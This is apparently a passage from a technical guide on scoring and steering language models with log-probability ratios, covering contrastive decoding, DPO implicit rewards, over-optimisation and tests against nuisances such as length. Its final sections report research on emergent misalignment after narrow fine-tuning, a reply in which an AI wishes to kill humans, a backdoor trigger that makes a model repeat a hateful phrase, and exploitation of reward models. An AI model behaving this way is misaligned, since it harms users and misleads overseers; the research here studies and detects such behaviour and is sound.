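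Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show how large the difference can be. They multiplied GPT-2's probabilities after the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to find physicists who were also authors. This is a product of two distributions instead of a ratio, but rescaling at each step causes the same problem. Token-by-token scoring overrated "a great guy", whose words are each plausible after both prompts, and underrated "Carl Sagan". Over 200 completions, the correlation with GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.958 for the whole-response scores and 0.090 for the token-by-token scores.

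One correction is to write complete responses token by token and then reweight them. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) notes that this corrects a response only after the system has finished writing it. The paper instead uses an algorithm that keeps several partial responses, updates their weights after each token, and replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones. In the example, a partial response beginning with "Ask" would receive a weight of 1.64 at the second step. With enough partial responses, the results approach the whole-response distribution.

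The extra work doesn't always help. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies a model's answer probabilities over several chains of reasoning, and there the same correction mostly changed the wording of answers. The correction probably matters most when an early choice determines which later ratios are possible.

### Contrastive decoding as extrapolation

In contrastive decoding, the large good model is usually also the base model. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, studied a version that works on logits, the scores a model turns into probabilities. Apart from an overall flattening of the distribution, it gives each token the logit

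L_G + λ(L_G − L_B),

where L_G and L_B are the token's logits under the good and bad models. Now suppose that a token's logit follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The formula continues that line past the good model, to a hypothetical model of size

(size of G) × (size of G / size of B)^λ.

With models of 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, each unit of λ multiplies the size of the imitated model by about 99. At λ = 1 the method imitates a model with 680 billion parameters, and at λ = 2 one with 67 trillion. A high λ is risky because few trends hold over such a large range of sizes.

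The straight line fails for obvious answers, which Chang and colleagues call obvious blindness. In their example, the clues in a question point to "bees". Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the large one also gives "invertebrates" a substantial probability. If the large model gave the two answers 0.60 and 0.15, and the small one 0.50 and 0.01, the ratios would be 1.2 and 15. At λ = 1 the weights would be 0.72 and 2.25, so "invertebrates" would win. The plausibility cutoff wouldn't remove it, because at c = 0.1 the threshold would be only 0.06.

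Their alternative, asymptotic probability decoding (APD), assumes that a token's probability levels off as models grow. During training, APD fits a decaying exponential curve to each likely token's probabilities under models of several sizes. It then adjusts the small model so that contrasting it with the large one gives the value at which the curve levels off. After training, APD runs only the large model and the adjusted small one, so it needs no more compute than contrastive decoding.

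The table gives the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's perplexity on correct answers, where lower is better. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in QASC it answers science questions.

| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | APD | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.26 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 2.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.38 | 6.18 | 5.88 | 8.14 |
| QASC, question only | 8.13 | 7.74 | 7.77 | 7.61 |
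| QASC, with relevant facts | 5.70 | 5.69 | 5.02 | 4.78 |

The last two rows support the diagnosis best. Adding the facts makes the answer obvious, and contrastive decoding then helps very little, while APD still helps. Accuracy changed less than perplexity, rising from 67.1% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA. In open-ended text from another model, OPT 6.7B, APD reduced the share of named entities not mentioned in the relevant Wikipedia pages, from 36.0% to 32.3%. APD also doubled the share of severely repetitive continuations, to about 5%.

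Extrapolation also needs a clear trend. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw false answers. Contrasting LLaMA 13B with LLaMA 7B lowered the 13B model's accuracy at picking the one true answer from 28.3% to 24.4%. The small difference in size between the two models may be the reason, although the method also lowered LLaMA 65B's accuracy by 1.5 points.

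### Ranking responses of different lengths

Ranking finished responses needs no rescaling, since each response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. The sum depends on length, however. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 nats per token in favour of the good model, a 100-token response scores 2 nats and a 500-token response of the same quality scores 10.

Length also matters when the average log-ratio is zero, because the scores of long responses vary more. Suppose each token's log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and the tokens are independent. The sum then has a standard deviation of 5 nats for 100 tokens and 10 nats for 400. The best of 16 short responses would typically score about 9 nats and the best of 16 long ones about 18, so choosing the highest score would favour long responses.

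The usual fix, as in GeDi, is to divide by the number of tokens. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this for the ratio between a model's new and old versions during training, and writes it as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

[G(y | x) / B(y | x)]^(1/n), for a response of n tokens.

Dividing the score by the number of tokens reverses the second problem. In the same example, the average has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats for 100 tokens and 0.025 for 400, so the best of 16 is now more likely to be short. Dividing also lets padding hide a serious fault. If one harmful sentence contributes −10 nats to a 20-token response, the average is −0.5, but it is only −0.05 if 180 neutral tokens are added.

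Whether to use the sum or the average depends on the property. A sum makes sense when the builder wants the total evidence about the source, and an average when the property is a style that runs throughout the text. For most rankings, it is safest to compare responses of similar length and to distrust the top result if switching from a sum to an average changes it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how well length alone explained the variation in DPO's implicit reward. Length explained more of it for a model with 1 billion parameters than for models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion, and more when a strong KL penalty kept the trained model close to its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to change relies on simple features. A small pair of models takes less compute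 to run, but its score needs a more careful check for the influence of length.

### Scores for unfinished responses

A builder may want to drop a bad response before it is finished. The log-ratio of the text so far is an obvious score for this, and it has a good theoretical justification when the good model is the optimum of preference training.

Let V(y′) be the value of a partial response y′, meaning the expected final reward if the optimal model finishes it, minus the price β charges for moving away from the reference along the way. At the optimum, each token's log-ratio, times β, equals the change in value that the token causes. When we add up the tokens, the intermediate values cancel:

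β log [π*(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] = V(y′) − V(no response yet).

For a finished response, the final reward replaces V(y′). So the partial sum measures how much V has increased since the prompt.

In the earlier painkiller example, with β = 0.5, the rewards were 0 for "It's fine", 1 for "Ask a pharmacist" and 2 for the padded version. Suppose both pharmacist answers start with "Ask". The value is 1.31 before the response and 1.63 after "Ask", so the partial score is +0.33. Stopping at the short advice lowers it to −0.31, and adding the padding raises it to +0.69. The partial score therefore reflects the higher reward for padding before any padding appears.

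This argument fails for two models that merely happen to differ, and it weakens when preference training stops short of the optimum.

### Weak-to-strong search

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses these partial scores to guide a large model with two small ones. The good model is a small model after DPO, and the bad model is the same model before DPO. The large model writes all the text, and its weights don't change.

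The search keeps W partial responses. The large model writes K possible continuations of each, all L tokens long. The small pair scores the W × K results by their log-ratio so far, and the search keeps the best W and repeats. If W is 1 and L is long enough to finish the response, this becomes best-of-n sampling, which writes n complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

The large model only has to produce text, so it can have a different tokenizer or be available only through an online service. Sampling from it also keeps most tokens like "NetMessage" out of the search, because the large model would rarely write them.

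These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr pair as the guide. The Zephyr model scored 13.2 by itself. Best-of-n used the same number of samples as the search, either 4 or 16.

| Large model | Unguided | Token-by-token steering | Best-of-n | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
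| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | different tokenizer | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | different tokenizer | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | no access | 19.6 | 20.1 |

A pair of weak models can clearly improve a stronger one. But much of the gain comes from choosing among several responses, and for GPT-3.5 the search scores only half a point higher than best-of-n. Token-by-token steering made both Llama 2 models slightly worse, even at the best of the four strengths tried. It did better on the simpler task of making film reviews positive, where changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", can do much to change the sentiment.

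Searching harder did not always help. In a summarisation test, a separate reward model stood in for human judgement. With GPT-2 XL as the large model, one partial response kept at a time and chunks of five tokens, the average reward changed with K as follows:

| Continuations per step (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.87 | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.20 |

Keeping eight partial responses with two continuations each gave a reward of 1.01, with as much computation as the setting in the last column. Zhou and colleagues think that keeping several candidates helps the search avoid dead ends. It also makes a chunk with a misleadingly high score less likely to displace all the other candidates. For film reviews, where the partial score is more reliable, the reward kept rising up to K = 16.

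### How selection finds the errors

The candidate with the highest score is often one whose score is too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense that gets a higher ratio than every sensible response. If we pick the highest-scoring response from 10, we get nonsense about 1% of the time. With 100 responses this rises to about 10%, and with 1,000 to about 63%. The average score of the chosen response also rises with the number of responses. A score can therefore be accurate on nearly all text and still often select nonsense when we search over many responses.

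If the errors are mild, selecting from more candidates still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. When quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of the winner's advantage in score reflects higher quality, however many candidates there are. Quality falls only if the largest errors occur on poor responses, as in the example with nonsense.

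Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully for language models. They used one reward model in place of the human judge and trained others on its labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers.

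One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^{λs}, where s is the candidate's score. If s is the log-ratio, this approximates the steering formula for whole responses, and the approximation improves with the number of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues proved that for several selection methods, under certain conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. That makes the best strength fairly easy to find, given some reliable quality ratings.

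Under the steering formula, average quality changes with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and the log-ratio among the steered responses. Increasing λ slightly therefore helps as long as higher-scoring responses still tend to be better, and stops helping once the covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to percentiles and then use this zero-covariance condition to set λ for soft best-of-n. In one test, they reversed the relation between score and quality for only the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring response.

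Soft selection does not fully solve the problem. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot-control models with 75 candidates and found only a modest benefit. No single selection strength was best for both safety and task success.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Training for too long with DPO has an effect similar to exploiting a reward model, even though DPO has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the trained models moved further from their references, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the best result often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 6.9-billion-parameter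 model was less prone to this decline than the smallest one, and showed almost none with IPO, which trains towards a fixed margin.

They attribute this to the weakness of the loss described earlier, which lets probability move to responses that nobody has rated. Suppose there are three responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one vote the other way. Splitting the probability equally between those two minimises the loss, but so does giving almost all of it to the third.

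Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs during training and how good the model's own summaries were. A log-ratio that ranks a test set well may therefore be a poor target for search.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Stopping when the loss on held-out data was lowest also didn't pick the best version available.

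Their remedy is to split the preference data, train a separate DPO-style model on each part, and give each response the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, before rescaling. A response then scores well only if every model gives it a high probability. With two or three models, the win rate rose and stayed up. Using more models could lower it, since each was trained on less data. The combined models' best win rates against their starting models were 76% for Llama and 87% for Mistral. The better of two earlier remedies reached 71% and 83%. Most of these results come from applying the rule token by token. Applying it to whole responses gave a higher win rate on Llama but took longer.

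We can use the same idea to rank responses by computing the log-ratio with several good models that share a reference and keeping the lowest. If the log-ratios for a response are 6, 5 and −2 nats, its score is −2. This removes errors that the models don't share, but a bias in all of the labels, such as one against a dialect, would remain.

### Signs of too much strength

A builder can't tell from the score that λ is too high, because the score normally keeps rising with λ. Checking requires a few hundred prompts, outputs at several values of λ, and ratings of those outputs from people or from a judge that shares as little as possible with the scoring models. If the average log-ratio rises between two values of λ but the ratings don't, the lower value is the better choice.

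Performance can peak at a modest steering strength. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* uses a table of words that are unusually common in texts of the wanted kind, and adds a constant to the logits of the best-matching candidates. Accuracy on reading level peaked at a constant of 1.5, which multiplies a word's odds by about 4.5, and fell at higher values. *CCTVBench* (2026) found that when models answered questions about traffic videos, contrastive decoding beyond a moderate strength also lowered scores and seemed to suppress valid evidence.

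Some warning signs can be detected without ratings. As λ rises, average length may drift steadily in one direction, phrases may start to repeat, responses to different prompts may become alike, or outputs may start to fail the familiarity check described earlier. In token-by-token steering, it also helps to look at the largest single-token log-ratios. If a few odd tokens account for most of a response's score, the limit on improbable tokens is too loose for that steering strength.

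When ranking with the score, the most useful habit is to read the top-scoring responses. A builder can draw 64 responses to a prompt and compare the highest-scoring one with the highest-scoring of four picked at random from the set. If people don't prefer the winner from the full set, the extra 60 responses have mostly added chances for the score to be wrong.

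## Testing whether the score tracks the property

A score can rank most test pairs correctly for the wrong reason. To check for this, a builder needs a few hundred pairs of responses to the same prompts, with human judgments of which response in each pair has more of the property. Neither scoring model should have trained on these pairs. The builder can then run four tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort: score the pairs with each model alone, vary the property and each suspected nuisance independently, compare the ratio with trivial interventions, and check the score against what models write. All four tests assume that the earlier overlap checks found no problem.

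### Scoring with each model alone

The log-ratio is a difference between two log-probabilities, and its accuracy may come from only one of them. To check, the builder can rank every pair separately by log G, −log B and the log-ratio. If log G alone is as accurate as the ratio, subtracting log B only adds the bad model's errors to the score. If −log B alone is as accurate, the score mainly measures how little a response resembles the bad model's text, so gibberish could also score well.

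For an implicit reward, this test means dropping the reference model and ranking responses by the trained model's log-probability alone. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) did this with ten DPO models, and accuracy clearly fell. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built around small factual errors and differences in style, reports a fall from 62.1% to 54.4% in one comparison and from 58.8% to 44.6%, worse than guessing, in another. So the reference model is needed, presumably because it cancels effects such as the low probability of long responses and rare names. But this doesn't show that the implicit reward tracks the property, since it would still include any learned preference for padding.

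When two scores have similar accuracy, we should look at the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose the ratio is right on 75% of 400 pairs and the good model alone on 70%. If only the ratio is right on 40 pairs and only the good model is right on 20, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. If the counts were 110 and 90, the difference in accuracy would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

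### The crossed test

A nuisance is easy to miss when it usually points the same way as the property. Suppose the better response is also the longer one in nine out of ten benchmark pairs. A score is right on 95% of the pairs where quality and length agree, and on 40% of the pairs where they conflict. Its accuracy on the benchmark is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

That accuracy is high, but a program that always picked the longer response would get 90%. A score that ignored length and was right on 85% of all pairs would be much more useful, even though its accuracy would be lower than both.

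The crossed test reports accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair, and we can use the two figures to estimate how strongly length affects the score if we assume everything else in the score is normally distributed. An accuracy of 95% means the average margin in favour of the better response is 1.64 standard deviations, and 40% means it is −0.25. Quality adds to the margin in both cases, while length adds to it in one and subtracts from it in the other. Quality therefore contributes (1.64 − 0.25)/2 = 0.70 standard deviations and length contributes (1.64 + 0.25)/2 = 0.95. Length affects the score about a third more than quality does, and on pairs of equal length the score would favour the better response about 76% of the time.

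A benchmark has fewer conflicting pairs than any other kind. With 100 of them, an observed accuracy of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so we could barely distinguish it from guessing. With 25, the margin is 19 points. Writing conflicting pairs on purpose is usually better than waiting for them to turn up.

RM-Bench is a crossed test of this kind that varies correctness and style. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the correct and incorrect responses, so knowing who wrote a response revealed little about whether it was correct. They produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine combinations for each prompt. In the hard combinations, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

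In one example, an explicit reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. One of the best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 70.1% accuracy, but only 46.6% on the hard combinations.

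RM-Bench retains some length bias even between responses of the same style. In its chat questions, the incorrect detailed responses are on average about 16% longer than the correct detailed ones. Anyone who builds a crossed test should compare the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses within each style.

For harmlessness, the obvious nuisance is refusal. A score that rewards any refusal does well on harmful requests and badly on innocent ones that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. RewardBench includes both. The table shows the accuracy of three implicit rewards, in percent:

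| Implicit reward | Prompts that deserve a refusal | Innocent prompts that sound alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 80.5 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 51.3 | 92.4 |

Tülu's score distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, while Qwen's favours refusals and Zephyr's favours answers. On a separate set of requests for dangerous content, Qwen's accuracy was 93% and Tülu's was 82%, so a builder who tested only on harmful requests could easily have picked the wrong model.

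### Many nuisances at once

Guessing every nuisance in advance is hard, but a language model can suggest candidates if it is given samples from both scoring models and asked to list the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a more elaborate one that uses sparse autoencoders (tools that break a model's internal state into separate features), and usually identified more abstract differences in behaviour.

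Each candidate then needs its own test. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of edit. Five add noise to the prompt, such as typos or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, for example by lengthening them, translating them or replacing words with synonyms. None of the edits is supposed to change which response is better.

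For each pair, they compute the reward model's confidence in the better response, σ(score difference), before and after the edit. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses across pairs. To see whether chance could explain the loss, they randomly flip the signs of the losses many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. They also correct for running ten tests, because at the usual 5% level the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40% if the tests were independent.

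On chat questions, changes to the responses did more damage than noise in the prompts, and translation and synonyms were the most common problems. An implicit reward may or may not be sensitive to style. Of two DPO models, Tülu 2 13B showed no significant loss under any of the ten edits, while SOLAR 10.7B had effect sizes of 0.77 for longer responses and 0.91 for Markdown formatting.

The confidence measure may barely change even when the log-ratio changes a lot. If an edit cuts the margin from 20 nats to 10, σ falls only from almost exactly 1 to 0.99995. For a summed log-ratio, it is better to test the change in the margin itself, or to multiply the margin by β before applying σ.

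### Trivial interventions

A method that uses the ratio may improve results through some side effect. Researchers can check for this by producing the side effect without the ratio. Those who study hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have done this in unusual detail.

These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. Several contrastive decoding methods try to prevent this by using one model twice. The good model gets the original picture and instruction, and the bad model is the same network with one of them altered. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the picture, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the picture. The bad model should rely more on guesswork, so subtracting its logits from the good model's should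 remove the guesses.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the methods don't work this way. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", where the right answer is "Yes" half the time. The table shows LLaVA 1.5 7B on two parts of POPE, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token:

| Method | COCO pictures: accuracy | Share of "Yes" | GQA pictures: accuracy | Share of "Yes" |
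|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Greedy with VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Greedy with SID | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |

Both methods made the model answer "Yes" more often. The spoiled version mostly answers "No", so subtracting its logits pushes the answer towards "Yes" whatever the picture shows. This shift helped on the COCO pictures, where the model had answered "Yes" too rarely, and hurt on the GQA pictures, where it already answered "Yes" too often.

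Yin and colleagues then tried two interventions that don't reduce hallucination. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave 87.6% on the COCO pictures. Changing the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close gave 89.6%, better than either contrastive method.

They also identified a second side effect, which appears when the model samples its answers. All three methods use the plausibility cutoff, which removes many of the mistakes caused by sampling. In one example, the model gives "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. With c = 0.1 the threshold is 9.12%, so the cutoff removes "Yes" and the model always answers correctly. On one part of POPE, the cutoff alone raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, while VCD reached 86.6%. On a harder part, the two were nearly equal, at 76.3% and 76.4%. Yin and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cutoff, which fits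 the results on the harder part better than those on the easier one.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to free descriptions. Three models described 500 photographs. The table shows a CHAIR score, the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph, so lower is better. All contrastive rows use c = 0.1 and λ = 1.

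| Method | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding is the best method in every column. The cutoff alone produces most of the same improvement, and adding a contrast to it usually makes the result worse. SID on LLaVA is an exception, beating the cutoff alone by 1.6 points, but with 500 descriptions the margin of error on each figure is about four points. When Bendre and colleagues replaced SID's contrast with random noise of similar size, the score was 51.5, practically the same as SID's.

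They also tested directly whether the contrast distinguishes hallucinations from correct answers. Among POPE questions that LLaVA answered "Yes", they compared the contrast for 257 hallucinations with that for 3,453 correct answers. For VCD, the AUC was 0.523, close to guessing, and the contrast pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes". ICD and SID did somewhat better, at 0.639 and 0.691. An artificial contrast that did target hallucinations scored 0.88 on the same test, so the test can detect such a contrast.

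Finally, they replaced the contrast with a single constant, added to the "Yes" side for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose this constant on the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but the effect must be small because they chose only one number and used so many questions.

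A likely reason for the failure is that the good and the bad model barely differ in the property, and subtraction cancels the information they share. Bendre and colleagues could still tell from the spoiled version's internal state whether an object was present, with an AUC between 0.78 and 0.94.

The evidence against these three methods is fairly strong, but it has less bearing on contrasts between two different language models. In Li and colleagues' experiments on open-ended text, for example, greedy decoding was so repetitive that it cannot explain why contrastive decoding did well. But it makes sense to compare contrastive decoding with the cutoff alone there too.

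The trivial interventions to try depend on how the score is used. For steering, they are greedy decoding, the cutoff without the ratio, and random noise with the same mean and spread as the log-ratios. For ranking, they are length, the amount of formatting, and the log-probability under an unrelated model. For a detector with a fixed threshold, a gain in accuracy may come entirely from a better threshold, so it helps to compare AUCs, which don't change when we add a constant to every score.

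### Checking the score against behaviour

A score can pass all of these tests on finished text and still reveal little about what a model does. If the score will be used to train a model, the surest test is a small training run. Zang and colleagues did this with ten of their reward models, training Llama 3 8B twice with each, once on ordinary prompts and once with the edits added. GPT-5 then compared the two trained models. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the worse the model trained with the edits did against its counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than choosing at random would.

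If the score will be used to pick the best of several responses, it should be tested on that task. On *RMGAP*, the Llama model's implicit reward ranked 55% of pairs correctly but picked the right response from a larger set only 31% of the time. The best explicit reward model did so 49% of the time.

### Log-ratios as a gauge of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to recommend violence in unrelated conversations. One candidate measure is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to harmful answers. Computing it takes one pass through each model and requires no judge.

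Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, report both this measure and actual behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each test prompt, they had one aligned answer a and one misaligned answer m. With M for the fine-tuned model and I for the original instruct model, their measure is

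(1/|m|) log [M(m)/I(m)] − (1/|a|) log [M(a)/I(a)],

where |m| and |a| are the numbers of tokens. This is the difference between the two answers' average log-ratios per token, and a positive value means that fine-tuning favoured the misaligned answer.

| Fine-tuned on | Average shift (nats per token) | Pairs with a positive shift | Misaligned answers when the model writes freely |
|---|---|---|---|
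| Medical advice | 0.448 | 50 of 50 | 26.8% |
| Financial advice | 0.470 | 50 of 50 | 34.5% |
| Sports advice | 0.412 | 49 of 50 | 27.3% |

These models misbehave in about a third of their answers, although the third column alone could suggest that they nearly always do. As with implicit rewards, fine-tuning can make an answer much more probable than it was under the original model without making it more probable than the other answer. On nine other prompts, the fine-tuned models' average preference for the misaligned answer was between −0.02 and +0.01 nats per token, so they gave the two answers about equal probability.

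Two features of the test pairs make the shifts harder to interpret. The medical model generated both answers in every pair, so they may suit its style. Haseeb and Tahir selected the 50 pairs in the table and also used them for other parts of the analysis. On ten further pairs, the average shift was only about 0.29 nats per token, and nine of the ten shifts were positive for each model.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging for the log-ratio. They identified five attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that seemed to contribute most to each model's misalignment. Switching these heads off reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.066 nats per token in the medical model, 0.110 in the sports model and 0.148 in the financial model. Replacing them with the original model's heads reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 16, 31 and 38 percentage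 points, respectively. The models with larger reductions in preference also had larger reductions in misaligned answers. A builder should look for this kind of agreement, although three models are too few to establish a relationship and the two interventions were not identical.

The choice of denominator can change the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen2.5 Coder 32B gave to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The versions were the base model, the instruct model, and a misaligned model made by fine-tuning the instruct model on insecure code. The base and misaligned models gave the reply similar probabilities, and the instruct model gave it a much lower one. Dividing the misaligned model's probability by the instruct model's therefore gives a high ratio, while dividing it by the base model's gives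 a ratio close to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reply has a log-probability of −40 nats under the base model, −42 under the misaligned model and −70 under the instruct model. The misaligned model's log-ratio to the instruct model is +28 nats, which looks alarming, while its log-ratio to the base model is −2 nats, which looks negligible. Both are correct, because the instruct model is the right denominator for measuring what the last round of fine-tuning changed, and the base model is the right one for testing whether the model has become worse than it was before any safety training.

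Giordani concludes that fine-tuning on insecure code mostly wears away earlier safety training and doesn't create new misbehaviour. The detailed evidence on probabilities comes from a single reply, although Giordani reports the same pattern across data sets. Similar probabilities for one text are also weak evidence that two models behave alike, since a base model gives some probability to almost anything people write.

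The behavioural measure also has to be good. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets each and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They calculated the shift in each behaviour as (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is its rate before fine-tuning and r′ its rate afterwards, so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5.

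The usual measure of misalignment, the share of misaligned answers to eight standard questions, captured the overall size of these shifts fairly well. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions, although discrimination had risen by 0.18. A log-ratio meant to track deception therefore needs to be tested against a measure of deception, not a general misalignment rate.

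Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and the shifts nearly disappeared. A log-ratio gauge needs the same control. If harmless fine-tuning also produces positive shifts on most pairs, the gauge is detecting fine-tuning in general. Their benchmark also measures capability separately, because a model that has become less competent can make mistakes that look like dishonesty.

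### Amplifying the difference to find rare behaviour

Every test so far needs the builder to know which behaviour to look for. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (August 2025) instead uses the ratio to produce behaviour that nobody thought to test. It samples each token using the logit formula for contrastive decoding, with a newly trained model as the good model and the same model before that training as the bad one. The output therefore exaggerates whatever the training changed.

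Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked what to do about an annoying husband, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With amplification at λ = 0.3, it did so once in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

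The method can also give early warning. After reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B complied with one harmful request about once in 100 attempts. 5% of the way through that training, it refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied once in 25. This took λ = 20 because the two models still differed very little. In a third experiment, a model had a hidden trigger that made it repeat a hateful phrase. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared once in 5,000 samples before amplification and once in 50 after.

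These rates don't measure how common a behaviour is in normal use, and Goodfire warns against reading them that way. Some answers that its AI judge labelled harmful also look fairly innocent, such as a suggestion to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving him. When the true rate is one in 10,000, even a very accurate judge may produce more false alarms than real cases, so a person has to read the samples. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* uses a related way of amplifying logit differences to look for behaviour deliberately hidden in a model.

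A builder can use the same method to see what raises a score. Sampling with the good and bad models in the formula, at a higher λ than the system will ever use, exaggerates whatever raises the ratio. If the amplified answers to medical questions are more careful but also full of bullet points, then bullet points are the next nuisance to check with the crossed test.
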